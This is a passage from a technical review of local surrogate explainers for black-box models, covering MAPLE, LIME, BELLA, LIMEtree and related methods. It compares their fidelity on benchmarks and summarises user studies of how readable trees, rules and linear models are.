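In the step example, the points lie between 0 and 1 when u is positive and between −1 and 0 when u is negative. A zero slope in a neighbourhood that ends abruptly near the input is therefore a warning that the feature may matter a great deal.

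This is an advantage over a list of coefficients, but it adds a plot for each feature the reader wants to check. Plumb and colleagues demonstrated it only on simulated data, and the borders would be less tidy with a real forest and several interacting features.

### How well MAPLE predicts the black box

Later papers tested MAPLE on more data. *RL-LIM* (Yoon, Arık and Pfister, 2019) compared four ways of choosing the neighbourhood, including MAPLE, on datasets with up to about 600,000 rows. The paper's own method, also called RL-LIM, trains a neural network to select the training points that best help a small surrogate reproduce the black box. The table gives R² for linear surrogates with two of the paper's four black boxes. Each task was to predict a count, such as the number of comments on a post.

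| Data and black box | LIME | SILO | MAPLE | RL-LIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog, boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.344 | 0.001 | 0.825 | 0.868 |
| Blog, neural network | −0.272 | 0.427 | 0.562 | 0.718 |
| Facebook, boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.221 | −0.431 | 0.680 | 0.707 |
| Facebook, neural network | 0.246 | 0.331 | −0.172 | 0.550 |
| News, boosted trees (XGBoost) | −0.247 | 0.455 | 0.701 | 0.753 |
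| News, neural network | 0.503 | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.976 |

MAPLE usually beat LIME by a wide margin, but not on the Facebook dataset, where MAPLE's R² was negative for three of the four black boxes and as low as −3.233 for one. The cause may be poor extrapolation, which is also a risk with LMTE's linear leaves.

The comparison with SILO partly fills the gap that the reviewers noticed. Across the 12 combinations of dataset and black box, MAPLE had the higher R² in seven and SILO in five. Feature selection helped a lot on Blog but hurt on Facebook, so it is not a reliable improvement.

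Yoon and colleagues also used the same weights to fit regression trees of depth three on two classification datasets. MAPLE's R² was between 0.86 and 0.98, and SILO's was similar. Forest weights can therefore work with a more expressive surrogate, although these black boxes were easier to imitate because most of their predictions were probably close to 0 or 1.

All of these scores compare the surrogate's output with the black box's only at the explained input. Matching the black box there isn't trivial for MAPLE, because that input was not in its training data. But a forest's weighted average, which has no slopes, could also do this well, so a good score doesn't show that MAPLE's slopes are right.

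The same limitation affects the main comparison in *BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023). BELLA fits a sparse linear model to the input's nearest neighbours in the data, tries larger and larger neighbourhoods, and keeps the one with the highest lower confidence bound on fit, which favours larger neighbourhoods as well as accurate ones. The next table averages results over 12 regression datasets with a neural network as the black box, except for its fourth row. Errors are rescaled so that datasets with different units can be averaged. Robustness measures how similar an explanation is to those of the five closest inputs, where 1 means identical.

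| | LIME | MAPLE | BELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the explained input | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Share of the training data covered | 3.8% | 24.6% | 49.5% |
| Robustness | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Features used on Superconductivity (out of 81) | 14 | 81 | 14 |
| Seconds per explanation | 3.97 | 0.02 | 21.86 |

MAPLE had the lowest error of the three on every dataset. SHAP's error was exactly zero throughout because its scores add up to the black box's output by construction, so a perfect match at one point proves little. Radulovic and colleagues also note that MAPLE gives extra weight to the input being explained. If that input was among the points used for fitting, part of MAPLE's lead follows automatically from this weighting.

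MAPLE's lower error came with much longer explanations, because Radulovic and colleagues limited LIME to the number of features that BELLA chose but let MAPLE keep nearly all the features. On the Wind dataset, BELLA's neighbourhood was the whole training set for every input, so its explanation was practically one global linear model, with an error of 1.69 against MAPLE's 1.15.

MAPLE's low robustness is harder to interpret. The measure counts every coefficient equally and treats any change of sign as complete disagreement, even between 0.001 and −0.001. A method that keeps dozens of nearly irrelevant features will therefore score badly. MAPLE's largest coefficients might be more consistent than its score of 0.66 indicates.

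A reviewer had worried about the time MAPLE takes to solve a new regression for every input, but this takes much less time than the thousands of queries that LIME makes.

### Whether the slopes are right

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, presented XAI-Bench, a set of artificial datasets with known distributions. Knowing the distribution makes it possible to calculate exactly what the black box returns on average when some features are unknown. Three of their measures are relevant here:

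- Faithfulness is the correlation between the features' scores and the change in the output when each feature is replaced by its expected value.
- Shapley agreement is the correlation with exact Shapley values.
- Infidelity adds noise to the features and compares the change in the output with the change that the scores imply (lower is better).

| Measure | Neural network: LIME | Neural network: MAPLE | Decision tree: LIME | Decision tree: MAPLE |
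|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.368 | 0.034 |
| Shapley agreement | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.745 | 0.685 |
| Infidelity | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.234 | 0.234 |

The neural network learned a sum of curves from correlated features, and the decision tree learned from simulated wine data. For the neural network, Liu and colleagues describe MAPLE as the most consistent method across their five measures. It was clearly best on infidelity, the measure closest to Plumb and colleagues' test at nearby points, but did worse than LIME on the other two measures in the table.

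On the decision tree, MAPLE's faithfulness was hardly better than that of random scores. The step example suggests that this is because MAPLE's forest finds the same borders as the tree, so much of the weight falls on points where the output doesn't change. But this can't be the whole explanation, because slopes that were pure noise would not agree so well with the Shapley values. On simulated forest fire data, also with a decision tree as the black box, MAPLE's faithfulness was again very low (0.080, against 0.449 for LIME), while its Shapley agreement was slightly higher than LIME's.

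*OpenXAI* (2022), a rival benchmark, repeats a criticism that models trained on XAI-Bench's data may not follow the rule that generated the data, which would undermine a comparison with that rule. The criticism affects the measures in the table much less, because they query the trained model. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) still uses XAI-Bench, though with LIME and SHAP as baselines rather than MAPLE.

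MAPLE did worse in a test in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023). They built models that are sums of separate effects, so that each effect's exact contribution is known, and measured the angle between the true contributions and those given by each explainer. On four real datasets and seven models, MAPLE's explanations were further from the true contributions than LIME's in six cases, and SHAP's were far closer than either.

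This test is unfavourable to any method that reports slopes, because Carmichael and Scheirer calculate MAPLE's contribution for a feature as the feature's coefficient times its value. If a feature's effect is u² and u is 0.8, the true contribution is 0.64, but a surrogate with the correct slope of 1.6 gives 1.28. MAPLE's poor results therefore show that its coefficients should not be read as contributions, but they are weaker evidence about whether the coefficients are good slopes. Carmichael and Scheirer also found that the explainers that best predicted a model's output did not always give the most faithful contributions, another reason to be cautious about the scores at the explained input.

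### When the output hides the border

Yoon and colleagues object that SILO and MAPLE train the forest without regard to the linear model that will use its weights. A forest groups points with similar outputs rather than the points with similar slopes that a linear surrogate needs.

They illustrate this with 11 independent features and a black box that returns x₁ + 2x₂ when x₁₀ is negative and x₃ + 2x₄ otherwise. The average output is zero on both sides of x₁₀ = 0, so splitting there first doesn't improve a forest's predictions, and SILO and MAPLE had difficulty finding the border. RL-LIM recovered the coefficients much better. LIME did worst, with coefficients more than 1.6 from the true ones in total distance, about the same error as averaging the two formulas (1.58). LIME-SUP's search, which compares linear fits, would find the border easily.

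Forests can be grown in a similar way. *Local Linear Forests* changes the tree splits to account for the regression fitted afterwards, and *Linear Aggregation in Tree-based Estimators* (2019) chooses splits that suit linear models in the leaves. Both methods are designed to improve predictions, but weights from such a forest would also suit MAPLE's surrogate better.

### Later uses of forest weights

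Most later work uses the weights to explain the forest itself rather than another black box. In *Forest Guided Smoothing*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) turn a forest into a local linear smoother whose bandwidth varies with location and direction. They use the smoother to assess feature importance and calculate confidence intervals, tasks that would be intractable for the original forest.

*Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) corrects a detail in the weights. Each tree in a forest usually trains on a random sample of the rows, so weights that count all the training points in a leaf don't reproduce the forest's predictions exactly. The corrected weights, called RF-GAP, exactly reproduce the forest's predictions for each training point when only the trees not trained on that point are used.

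*Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (Rosaler, Vamvourellis and Desai, 2023) presents such weights as an explanation in their own right. The reader sees which training examples a prediction rests on and how much each one counts, alongside SHAP scores for the features. If the forest was often wrong about those examples, the new prediction deserves less trust. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) similarly uses RF-GAP weights to estimate the uncertainty of individual predictions.

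MAPLE could also show the training points it weights most heavily. For a house price, a few comparable houses may be easier to understand than 54 coefficients, and would let the reader judge whether the neighbourhood makes sense.

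## How much fidelity the richer surrogates gain

In the worked example, every richer family matches the black box more closely than a linear surrogate when the neighbourhood is large. For the fits from earlier sections, the table gives R² on the original square, where u and v run from −1 to 1, and on a square a quarter as wide.

| Surrogate | Numbers to fit | R², original square | R², quarter-width square |
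|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | 0.385 | 0.909 |
| Additive, with squares | 5 | 0.487 | 0.924 |
| Tree with four leaves, cut at zero | 7 | 0.577 | 0.724 |
| Two linear leaves | 7 | 0.865 | 0.980 |
| Linear with a product | 4 | 0.897 | 0.985 |
| Full quadratic | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Shrinking the square improves the linear surrogate's fit more than switching to any other family except the full quadratic. It also reduces the other families' advantage over the linear surrogate. The product term raises R² by 0.512 on the original square but by only 0.076 on the small one. The tree fits worse than the linear surrogate, and better cuts would raise its R² only to about 0.86.

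In relative terms, though, most families' advantage doesn't shrink. Two linear leaves, for example, remove 78% of the linear surrogate's squared error on both squares.

### Ten headline results

With real black boxes, the reported gains range from slight to very large.

| Method | Headline result | Baseline | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLIME | Mean squared error 3.8% and 2.9% lower | LIME | One staffing dataset |
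| SPEX | R² of 0.76 instead of 0.62 | The better of two linear fits | Random masks of film reviews (256–511 words) |
| ProxySPEX | 15% to 25% more faithful | Lasso | Random masks of texts and captioned images |
| LIMEtree | Loss of 0.005 instead of 0.027 | LIME | ImageNet photographs with segments hidden |
| LORE | More decisions reproduced in six of nine tests | LIME | The explained input |
| NDT-LIME | Average R² of 0.75 instead of 0.51 | Linear LIME | Perturbed samples from eight datasets |
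| SurvNAM | C-index of 0.687 instead of 0.676 | The forest it explains | Actual survival of breast cancer patients |
| HF-LIME | RMSE 32% lower | LEMON | New samples in a ball around the input |
| LIME-SUP | R² of 0.754 instead of 0.588 | K-LIME | Test rows from personal loan data |
| MAPLE | Lower error on seven of eight datasets | LIME | Random points near the input |

These figures can't be ranked against each other. SurvNAM's doesn't measure fidelity, and LORE's counts matching decisions, which is weak evidence of how closely a surrogate follows a probability. Several of the others can be converted into reductions in mean squared error: about 4% for QLIME, 37% for SPEX, 40% for LIME-SUP, 49% for NDT-LIME, 54% for HF-LIME and 81% for LIMEtree. Even this order means little, because the studies used different black boxes, data and neighbourhoods. Bramhall and colleagues tested QLIME on personnel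 records, which may have had little curvature for a parabola to capture, while LIMEtree's large trees explained images whose segments interact strongly.

The baseline matters just as much. HF-LIME's headline figure would be twice as large if the baseline were LIME instead of LEMON. LIME is not a fixed baseline either, because papers describe its sampling differently. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe it as sampling from the distribution of the whole dataset, regardless of the input. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, describe it as sampling around the input.

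Poyiadzi and colleagues reviewed how six methods choose their samples, and plotted the neighbourhoods that several of them generate for the same input and the same neural network. The neighbourhoods differed greatly, with some spread around the input and others concentrated at the boundary between the classes. They concluded that the resulting explanations are generally incomparable, because the methods extract different information from the black box. A rejected loan applicant may want to know how accepted applicants differ, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination. High fidelity in the neighbourhood that suits one of these users does not make up for low fidelity in the neighbourhood that suits the other.

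### Why only fresh samples count

A full quadratic or a model tree can reproduce any line, so when fitted by least squares it always matches its own samples at least as well as a linear surrogate does. As with PALE's cubic, a lower error on those samples gives no information about the black box.

A richer surrogate can even appear to gain fidelity while losing it. With ten features and 200 samples, if the 55 extra terms of a full quadratic described nothing real, they would still lower the mean squared error on those samples by 29%, but would raise it by roughly 40% on fresh samples.

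Fresh samples are easy to get by querying the black box again. The tests of HF-LIME, SPEX, ProxySPEX and LIME-SUP used new samples or held-out rows, but the tests of LMTE did not. LIMEtree's image tests didn't need them, because Sokol and Flach fitted the trees to every possible combination of segments.

A tree with constant leaves can do worse than a line even on the samples used to fit it. This is how the plain tree in the NDT-LIME experiments could lose on Diabetes and Ames Housing. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos added hidden layers to the black box, the plain tree's fidelity levelled off or dropped after two or three layers.

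### Moving the samples instead

A linear surrogate may fit badly because its samples are in the wrong place. Laugel and colleagues show this with a random forest trained on the half-moons dataset. They used LIME to explain three inputs at different points along the curved class boundary. LIME drew similar lines for all three, although the nearby boundary ran in different directions. Its fidelity was also worse close to the input than further away. Features that matter across the whole dataset had hidden the ones that matter locally.

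Their remedy keeps the linear model. It generates points in a growing sphere around the input until the black box classifies one differently from the input. It then draws all its samples from a ball centred on that point, so they lie on both sides of the nearest boundary, and fits the linear model to them.

Laugel and colleagues compared this method with LIME at its default kernel width and at a narrower width tuned for each dataset. They scored every method on points spread evenly around the explained input, so that their method gained no advantage from being tested where it had sampled. The scores are AUC, the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other, and guessing would score 0.5.

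| Data | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Samples at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width was nearly enough on the half-moons dataset. On the four real datasets, tuning changed little, while moving the samples raised the AUC by 0.09 to 0.15 over the tuned version, a large gain given that the explanation stays as short as before.

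However, AUC measures only the order of the surrogate's outputs, so a line could score 1 and still give badly wrong probabilities. AUC also requires points from both classes, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a test radius too small to reach the boundary is a problem. The line describes the nearest boundary rather than the area around the input, and that boundary may be far away if the black box classifies the input with confidence. A regression model has no such boundary.

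HF-LIME changes both the samples and the surrogate family, replacing LIME's line with a spline. LEMON changes only the samples, so comparing both with LIME separates the two effects. Better sampling accounts for more of the total reduction in RMSE than the spline does at every kernel width tested. Its share is 73% at a width of 0.1, 56% at a width of 1, and about 90% at the two largest widths, where LIME's line has to extrapolate.

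### The size of the neighbourhood

*Understanding surrogate explanations* treats the size of the neighbourhood, which it calls coverage, as a third quantity to weigh against fidelity and complexity. Its experiments sample evenly from a ball around the input and vary the radius. When the black box was a neural network trained on half-moons, a linear classifier became less accurate as the ball grew, and the coefficient of one feature changed from negative to positive. On a dataset where one class surrounds the other, a decision tree of unlimited depth needed fewer splits as the ball shrank. On diabetes data, smaller balls allowed higher accuracy with the same number of non-zero coefficients or fewer.

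These demonstrations are small, but they show that a fair comparison must report each surrogate's complexity and the size of its ball as well as its fidelity. A simple surrogate over a small ball can be as faithful as a complex one over a large ball. At equal fidelity and complexity, the larger ball is preferable because the explanation applies to more inputs.

A richer family's gain can therefore be expressed as how much larger a neighbourhood it can cover at a given fidelity. In the worked example, a linear surrogate keeps R² at 0.9 or above on squares with a half-width of up to 0.26. The limit is 0.29 with squared terms, 0.73 with two linear leaves and 0.97 with a product term. The surrogate with the product term uses one more coefficient than the linear one and covers more than 13 times the area. The extra area is worthless to someone who only wants to know about tiny changes to the input.

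In HF-LIME's results, the spline's percentage advantage over LEMON is smaller at a kernel width of 1 than at 0.1, but the absolute difference in RMSE is larger, at 0.047 compared with 0.013. On a probability, 0.013 is about one percentage point, which few readers would notice, and 0.047 is almost five.

No single width suits every input. Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, in *MASALA*, explained 20 predictions with CHILLI, a variant of LIME that follows the distribution of the training data, and found that the best width differed from one prediction to the next. Their own method, MASALA, avoids setting a kernel width:

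1. For each feature, it compares the black box's predictions across the dataset with the feature's values, and divides the range into segments where the relationship is roughly a straight line.
2. It collects the data points that fall into the same segment as the input on every feature.
3. It fits a linear model to those points.

In one test, the black box was a set of boosted trees that predicts how long a jet engine will last. MASALA's average error at the explained inputs was 35.9, compared with 60.5 for CHILLI and 67.0 for LIME at their best widths. In another test, the black box was a neural network that predicts the air temperature at Heathrow Airport. MASALA's error was 0.50, while LIME's was 0.00 at the narrowest width and 4.66 at the widest.

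Anwar and colleagues compared outputs only at the explained input, so neither result is strong evidence about fidelity in a neighbourhood. A surrogate fitted to a tiny region will nearly always match the model at that input, which explains LIME's perfect score on the temperatures. On the engine data, LIME had the same average error, 70.84, and the same spread between runs at three different widths. This suggests that LIME's fit had failed, perhaps because almost no sample had any weight in a space with so many features. MASALA's lead over LIME may therefore be due more to that failure than to MASALA's own regions.

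MASALA also looks at one feature at a time, so it can miss regions that an interaction creates. In the worked example, it would be unlikely to divide the range of v, and it could still assign v no effect at the origin.

### Changing only the family

The cleanest way to test a richer surrogate family is to fit every surrogate to the same samples and score them all on the same new samples. Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 come close to this.

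The best of these comparisons for tabular data is HF-LIME against LEMON. For images, the linear surrogate and the tree received identical inputs in LIMEtree's tests. For text, Kang and colleagues gave every method the same number of masks, and SPEX kept its lead when they varied that number. In all three comparisons, the richer surrogates clearly captured something that a linear one could not.

The NDT-LIME experiments look similar but are harder to trust as a test of richer surrogates. They include BayLIME, which uses the same perturbations and weights as standard LIME and also fits a linear model, but by Bayesian regression. Its average R² over the eight datasets is 0.60, compared with 0.51 for standard LIME, even though its model is no more flexible. The plain tree also averages 0.60, so replacing the linear model with a tree gained no more, on average, than changing how the linear model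 was fitted.

A likely reason is the penalty on large coefficients. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that this penalty can dominate LIME's fit when the samples have small weights, which would flatten the line and lower its R². BayLIME instead estimates the strength of the penalty from the samples. If so, part of the neural tree's lead over standard LIME comes from LIME's unnecessarily poor linear fit. The neural tree's average of 0.75 is still well above BayLIME's, so its flexibility probably helps too.

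In the same experiments, OptiLIME, which searches for the best kernel width for each input, averages 0.51, the same as standard LIME. This may not mean that tuning the width is useless. OptiLIME also selects for stability, which favours wide kernels. The formula that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos give for R² also counts all perturbed samples equally, so a surrogate that concentrates on the closest ones scores lower for fitting the rest poorly.

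### The cost in queries and stability

Fitting more coefficients usually takes more queries. Even after the savings that Butler and colleagues achieved, ProxySPEX makes thousands of queries for a long review, while ContextCite's linear surrogate can be fitted with 32. With so few queries, a search for interactions would have very little data, and a linear surrogate may be more faithful even if the black box has many interactions.

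Extra coefficients can also make an explanation vary more from run to run, but they don't always. When a surrogate leaves out a real effect, that effect acts like noise in the estimates of the others. In the worked example, a linear surrogate fitted to 100 random samples gives v a slope that is typically about 0.16 away from its long-run value of zero. Adding the product term reduces the typical deviation to about 0.05, and the full quadratic recovers the same coefficients every time. Terms that capture no real effect make the estimates vary more, because they use up samples without explaining anything.

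Shrestha and colleagues call HF-LIME more stable than LEMON because, in most cases, its RMSE varies slightly less from one explained input to another. This shows that the quality of the fit is more consistent across the dataset, but two runs on the same input could still produce different knots and different scores.

### Testing whether a line is enough

Because the gain depends so much on the input, an explainer could check each input before choosing a surrogate family. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested this when they introduced LIME, and APE (Adapted Post-hoc Explanations, 2022) does it for classifiers.

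APE finds the point closest to the input that the black box assigns to a different class, then samples a neighbourhood around that point wide enough to include the input. It tests whether the samples of each class form a single cluster and whether each sample's nearest neighbour has the same class, as it should if the classes are cleanly separated. If both tests succeed, APE fits a linear model and widens the neighbourhood as long as the fit stays equally good. Otherwise it returns a rule from Anchors or a tree of depth three, along with an example from each cluster on the other side of the boundary.

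The evaluation of APE covered 12 tabular datasets and five types of black box. Linear surrogates agreed with the black box about 12 percentage points more often on inputs that passed APE's tests for a linear explanation than on inputs that failed. Whether an input passed depended mainly on the data. Nearly every input passed in the Titanic passenger records, but nearly none did in a set of blood donation records. Choosing the surrogate family for each input raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points over always using LIME or the boundary-centred linear surrogate of Laugel and colleagues.

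The tests clearly carry some information, but they also reject linear surrogates that work. On a mortality dataset with a neural network as the black box, every input failed the tests, although the linear surrogates matched the black box's class on all the test samples. The developers also didn't compare APE with a method that always returns a rule or a tree, so the 21 points could come mostly from using rules and trees, with the choice between families adding little.

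Testing on held-out queries is more direct and needs no theory about clusters. An explainer that has made 5,000 queries can fit both a line and a richer surrogate to 4,000 of them, score both on the other 1,000, and keep the line unless the richer surrogate is better by enough to matter to the reader. This also works for regression, and it measures the gain for the particular input instead of predicting it.

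## How much readability they give up

More faithful surrogates usually have more parts, and the number of parts is the easiest cost to count. This is what a reader faces with ten features:

| Surrogate family | Whole surrogate | To predict one output | To predict the effect of changing one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11 coefficients | 11 coefficients | 1 slope |
| Linear and squares | 21 coefficients | 21 coefficients | 2 coefficients |
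| Full quadratic | 66 coefficients | 66 coefficients | 11 coefficients |
| Ten words and all their pairs | 56 coefficients | Up to 56 coefficients | Up to 10 coefficients |
| Additive curves | 10 plots, 1 intercept | 10 heights, 1 intercept | 1 plot |
| Tree of depth three | 7 conditions, 8 values | 3 conditions, 1 value | 2 paths |
| The same tree with soft splits | 7 conditions, 8 values | All of them | All of them |
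| Four linear leaves | 3 conditions, 44 coefficients | 2 conditions, 11 coefficients | 1 slope, or two leaves' models if the change crosses a border |
| Complete tree on binary features | 1,023 conditions, 1,024 values | 10 conditions, 1 value | 2 paths |

MAPLE belongs in the first row because its forest affects only the weights. LORE shows a main rule of about four or five conditions, no matter how many features there are.

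The ranking depends on the column. A tree of depth three has more parts than a linear surrogate, but a reader needs only four of them to predict an output. Families without interactions do better in the last column. To work out the effect of one feature in the full quadratic, a reader needs 11 coefficients and the values of the other nine features.

Some parts are also harder to use than others. A reader can see at a glance whether an income is above 900, but has to multiply and add to use a coefficient. The Lasso can also reduce the number of parts by making a linear surrogate or a list of interactions sparser.

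### Short answers from large surrogates

Sokol and Flach defend complete trees by arguing that a single statement, such as a counterfactual, stays short however large the tree is. The same argument applies to every family of surrogates. If software fills in the values of all the features except one, any surrogate becomes a single curve. In the worked example, the full quadratic u + u² + 2uv becomes 2u + u² when v is 0.5.

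But someone who has learned only that curve can't tell that it changes to u² when v is −0.5. Software that can answer a what-if question from the surrogate could usually get the exact answer from the black box instead. The advantage of a surrogate is that a person can work out many answers from it without asking again, which requires understanding more than one output.

Short statements can also be hard to follow. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judged loan applications with help from an AI system. Those who received counterfactuals reported understanding their explanations less well than those who received feature scores did. Twelve participants described rules as useful and easy to understand, while six described counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read. These self-reports don't show which explanation people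 could use correctly.

### The pilot study of LIMEtree

In *LIMETREE*, Sokol and Flach tested both participants' opinions and their performance, but with only eight people. Six had a background in machine learning, and three of the eight were familiar with methods for explaining AI.

Participants saw an image divided into three segments, each containing one object, such as a cat, a dog or a ball. For each object, Sokol and Flach explained the black box's two most relevant classes (e.g. golden retriever and Labrador retriever for the dog). This took six explanations with LIME and one tree with LIMEtree, which had a depth of three according to the first version of *LIMETREE*. After a short tutorial on reading the tree, every participant used both methods in random order, without knowing the methods' names.

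For each method, participants answered six questions of the same kind, such as whether the presence of the cat raises, lowers or does not change the black box's confidence that there is a dog. They had first answered similar questions by intuition. Those answers hardly overlapped with their later ones, which suggests that participants used the explanations.

Participants answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME, whichever method they saw first. Yet all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use and found it difficult or very difficult to get explanations out of the tree. Sokol and Flach conclude that participants misread LIME's explanations and were overconfident about them. They consider the result promising for LIMEtree because software could extract the answers from the tree.

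The difference in ratings is striking because it was unanimous, even in a group with so much technical experience. The difference in correct answers is much less certain. Eight people answering six questions give 48 answers per method. If 25% is a relative gain, correct answers might have risen from 24 to 30. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five, even if all the answers were independent. If it means 25 percentage points, they might have risen from 24 to 36, which is harder to attribute to chance, although answers from the same person about the same image are not independent.

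The study also can't separate the effect of an explanation's form from the effect of its fidelity. With three segments, a complete tree of depth three can match the black box exactly, while LIME's linear surrogates may have been wrong about some versions of the image. The questions also suited the tree because they were about a dog in general. If the cat made "golden retriever" more likely and "Labrador retriever" less likely, a reader of LIME's explanations would have had to combine two conflicting coefficients.

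### Trees, equations and tables

Trees also did better in a much larger experiment. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of 930. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two to five features. For each model, they first worked out the yes-or-no output for one input. They then predicted the output after a small change to that input, without a worksheet for redoing the calculation.

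| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns. After the change, participants did no better than guessing with the neural network, even though its hidden layer had only three neurons. This suggests that people may struggle to follow NDT-LIME's soft splits in full, since a soft tree of depth three has seven neurons in its first layer and eight in its second.

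The advantage of trees over logistic regression is less relevant to LIME. To use logistic regression, participants had to multiply each input by its coefficient, add up the results and then calculate a probability with an exponent. A reader of a linear surrogate can skip the last step, and often only wants to know which features matter and in which direction.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to produce each output. For trees, people made more mistakes as this number grew. The number of operations depends on the length of the path, not on the size of the tree. In one of their trees, an output five levels down took 17 operations and one ten levels down took 32. This supports Sokol and Flach's argument that a large tree can still give usable answers, but only where the paths are short. In a complete tree, every path runs the full depth of the tree.

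A decision table may be easier to read than a tree with the same contents. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions involve weighted sums of features. Tables did significantly better than the other formats on users' accuracy, speed and confidence, and users voted them the easiest to use. An eight-row table could hold everything in the tree from the LIMEtree pilot, so some of the difficulty participants reported may have come from the diagram. Tables lose this advantage as features are added, because each new feature doubles the number of rows.

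### Which kinds of length matter

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the complexity of rule sets to see what slows people down. They wrote the rules by hand and presented them as a machine's advice on meals or medicines for aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people but excluded all but 367, mostly for failing the practice questions. Participants predicted the advice, checked a given piece of advice, or decided whether a changed input would make it right or wrong.

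Each extra line added about one second to the response time, and each extra term in a rule's output added about two. Each new concept (a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules) added about six seconds. Only the effect of new concepts was significant in both the meal and the medicine experiments. Going from two lines to ten therefore added eight or nine seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24. Repeating the same condition in several lines had no significant effect.

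The last result is good news for rules taken from a tree. Written out as a list, every rule repeats the condition at the root, which makes the list look longer than it feels to use. The cost of new concepts is a warning against clever changes of features. If a surrogate used u + v and u − v to avoid a product term in the worked example, readers would have to learn what the two new features mean. (Lage and colleagues tested logical combinations and not sums, so the cost could be different.)

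None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so difficulty showed up as extra time. They had also excluded the people who struggled most. A reader in a hurry might make mistakes instead of slowing down.

The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. People usually took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed input than to predict the advice, and their answers were less accurate. These are the questions that someone with a rejected loan application is most likely to ask.

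### Eight coefficients can be too many

Linear surrogates can be hard to read too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. The two-feature and eight-feature versions made the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

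The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practising on ten apartments, those who were given a model guessed what it would predict for new ones, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw two coefficients guessed the model's predictions best. People who saw eight did worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients and had only the practice examples. A second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices gave the same result.

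The eight coefficients described the model exactly but were still harder to use than a few examples, so low fidelity can't explain the difficulty. This counts against MAPLE's explanations, which had about 54 coefficients on one dataset, and against fitting a linear model in every leaf of a large tree. It also suggests that a sparse linear surrogate loses much of its readability advantage well before it reaches ten features.

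Visible coefficients also made it harder to notice a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to that prediction than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In the fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared.

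### Acceptance is not understanding

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) collected nearly 3,000 judgments of rules from 390 people and found no evidence that they preferred shorter rules. In two of the four subject areas, they preferred longer ones. People may therefore accept a more faithful surrogate almost as readily even if its rules are longer.

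Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish plausibility, how readily people accept an explanation, from comprehensibility, how accurately they can apply it. Their experiment measured only plausibility. An extra condition can make a rule more convincing without helping people predict the black box's output.

In an experiment described in *Features of Explainability* (2022), participants used a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. Those who saw rules contrasting the advice with an alternative said they understood the system better than those who saw no explanation. But they were no better at predicting what it would do, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

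### False confidence or no explanation

The case for richer surrogates is that an explanation can be easy to read but wrong. The linear surrogate in the worked example is easy to read but wrongly makes v look irrelevant, and its simplicity makes this worse because it gives readers no reason to doubt it. The LIMEtree pilot fits this argument, since its participants found LIME easy but still did worse with it. Lage and colleagues also cite a study of a recommender system by Kulesza and colleagues (2013), in which more complete explanations were important for understanding accurately how the system worked.

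The opposing argument is that an explanation should be judged by whether the reader learns from it, which the surrogate's fidelity doesn't guarantee. A full quadratic with 66 coefficients may match the black box perfectly, but a person who can't use it learns nothing and may trust it simply because it looks thorough. The eight-coefficient model shows that this can happen even when the explanation is linear and perfectly accurate.

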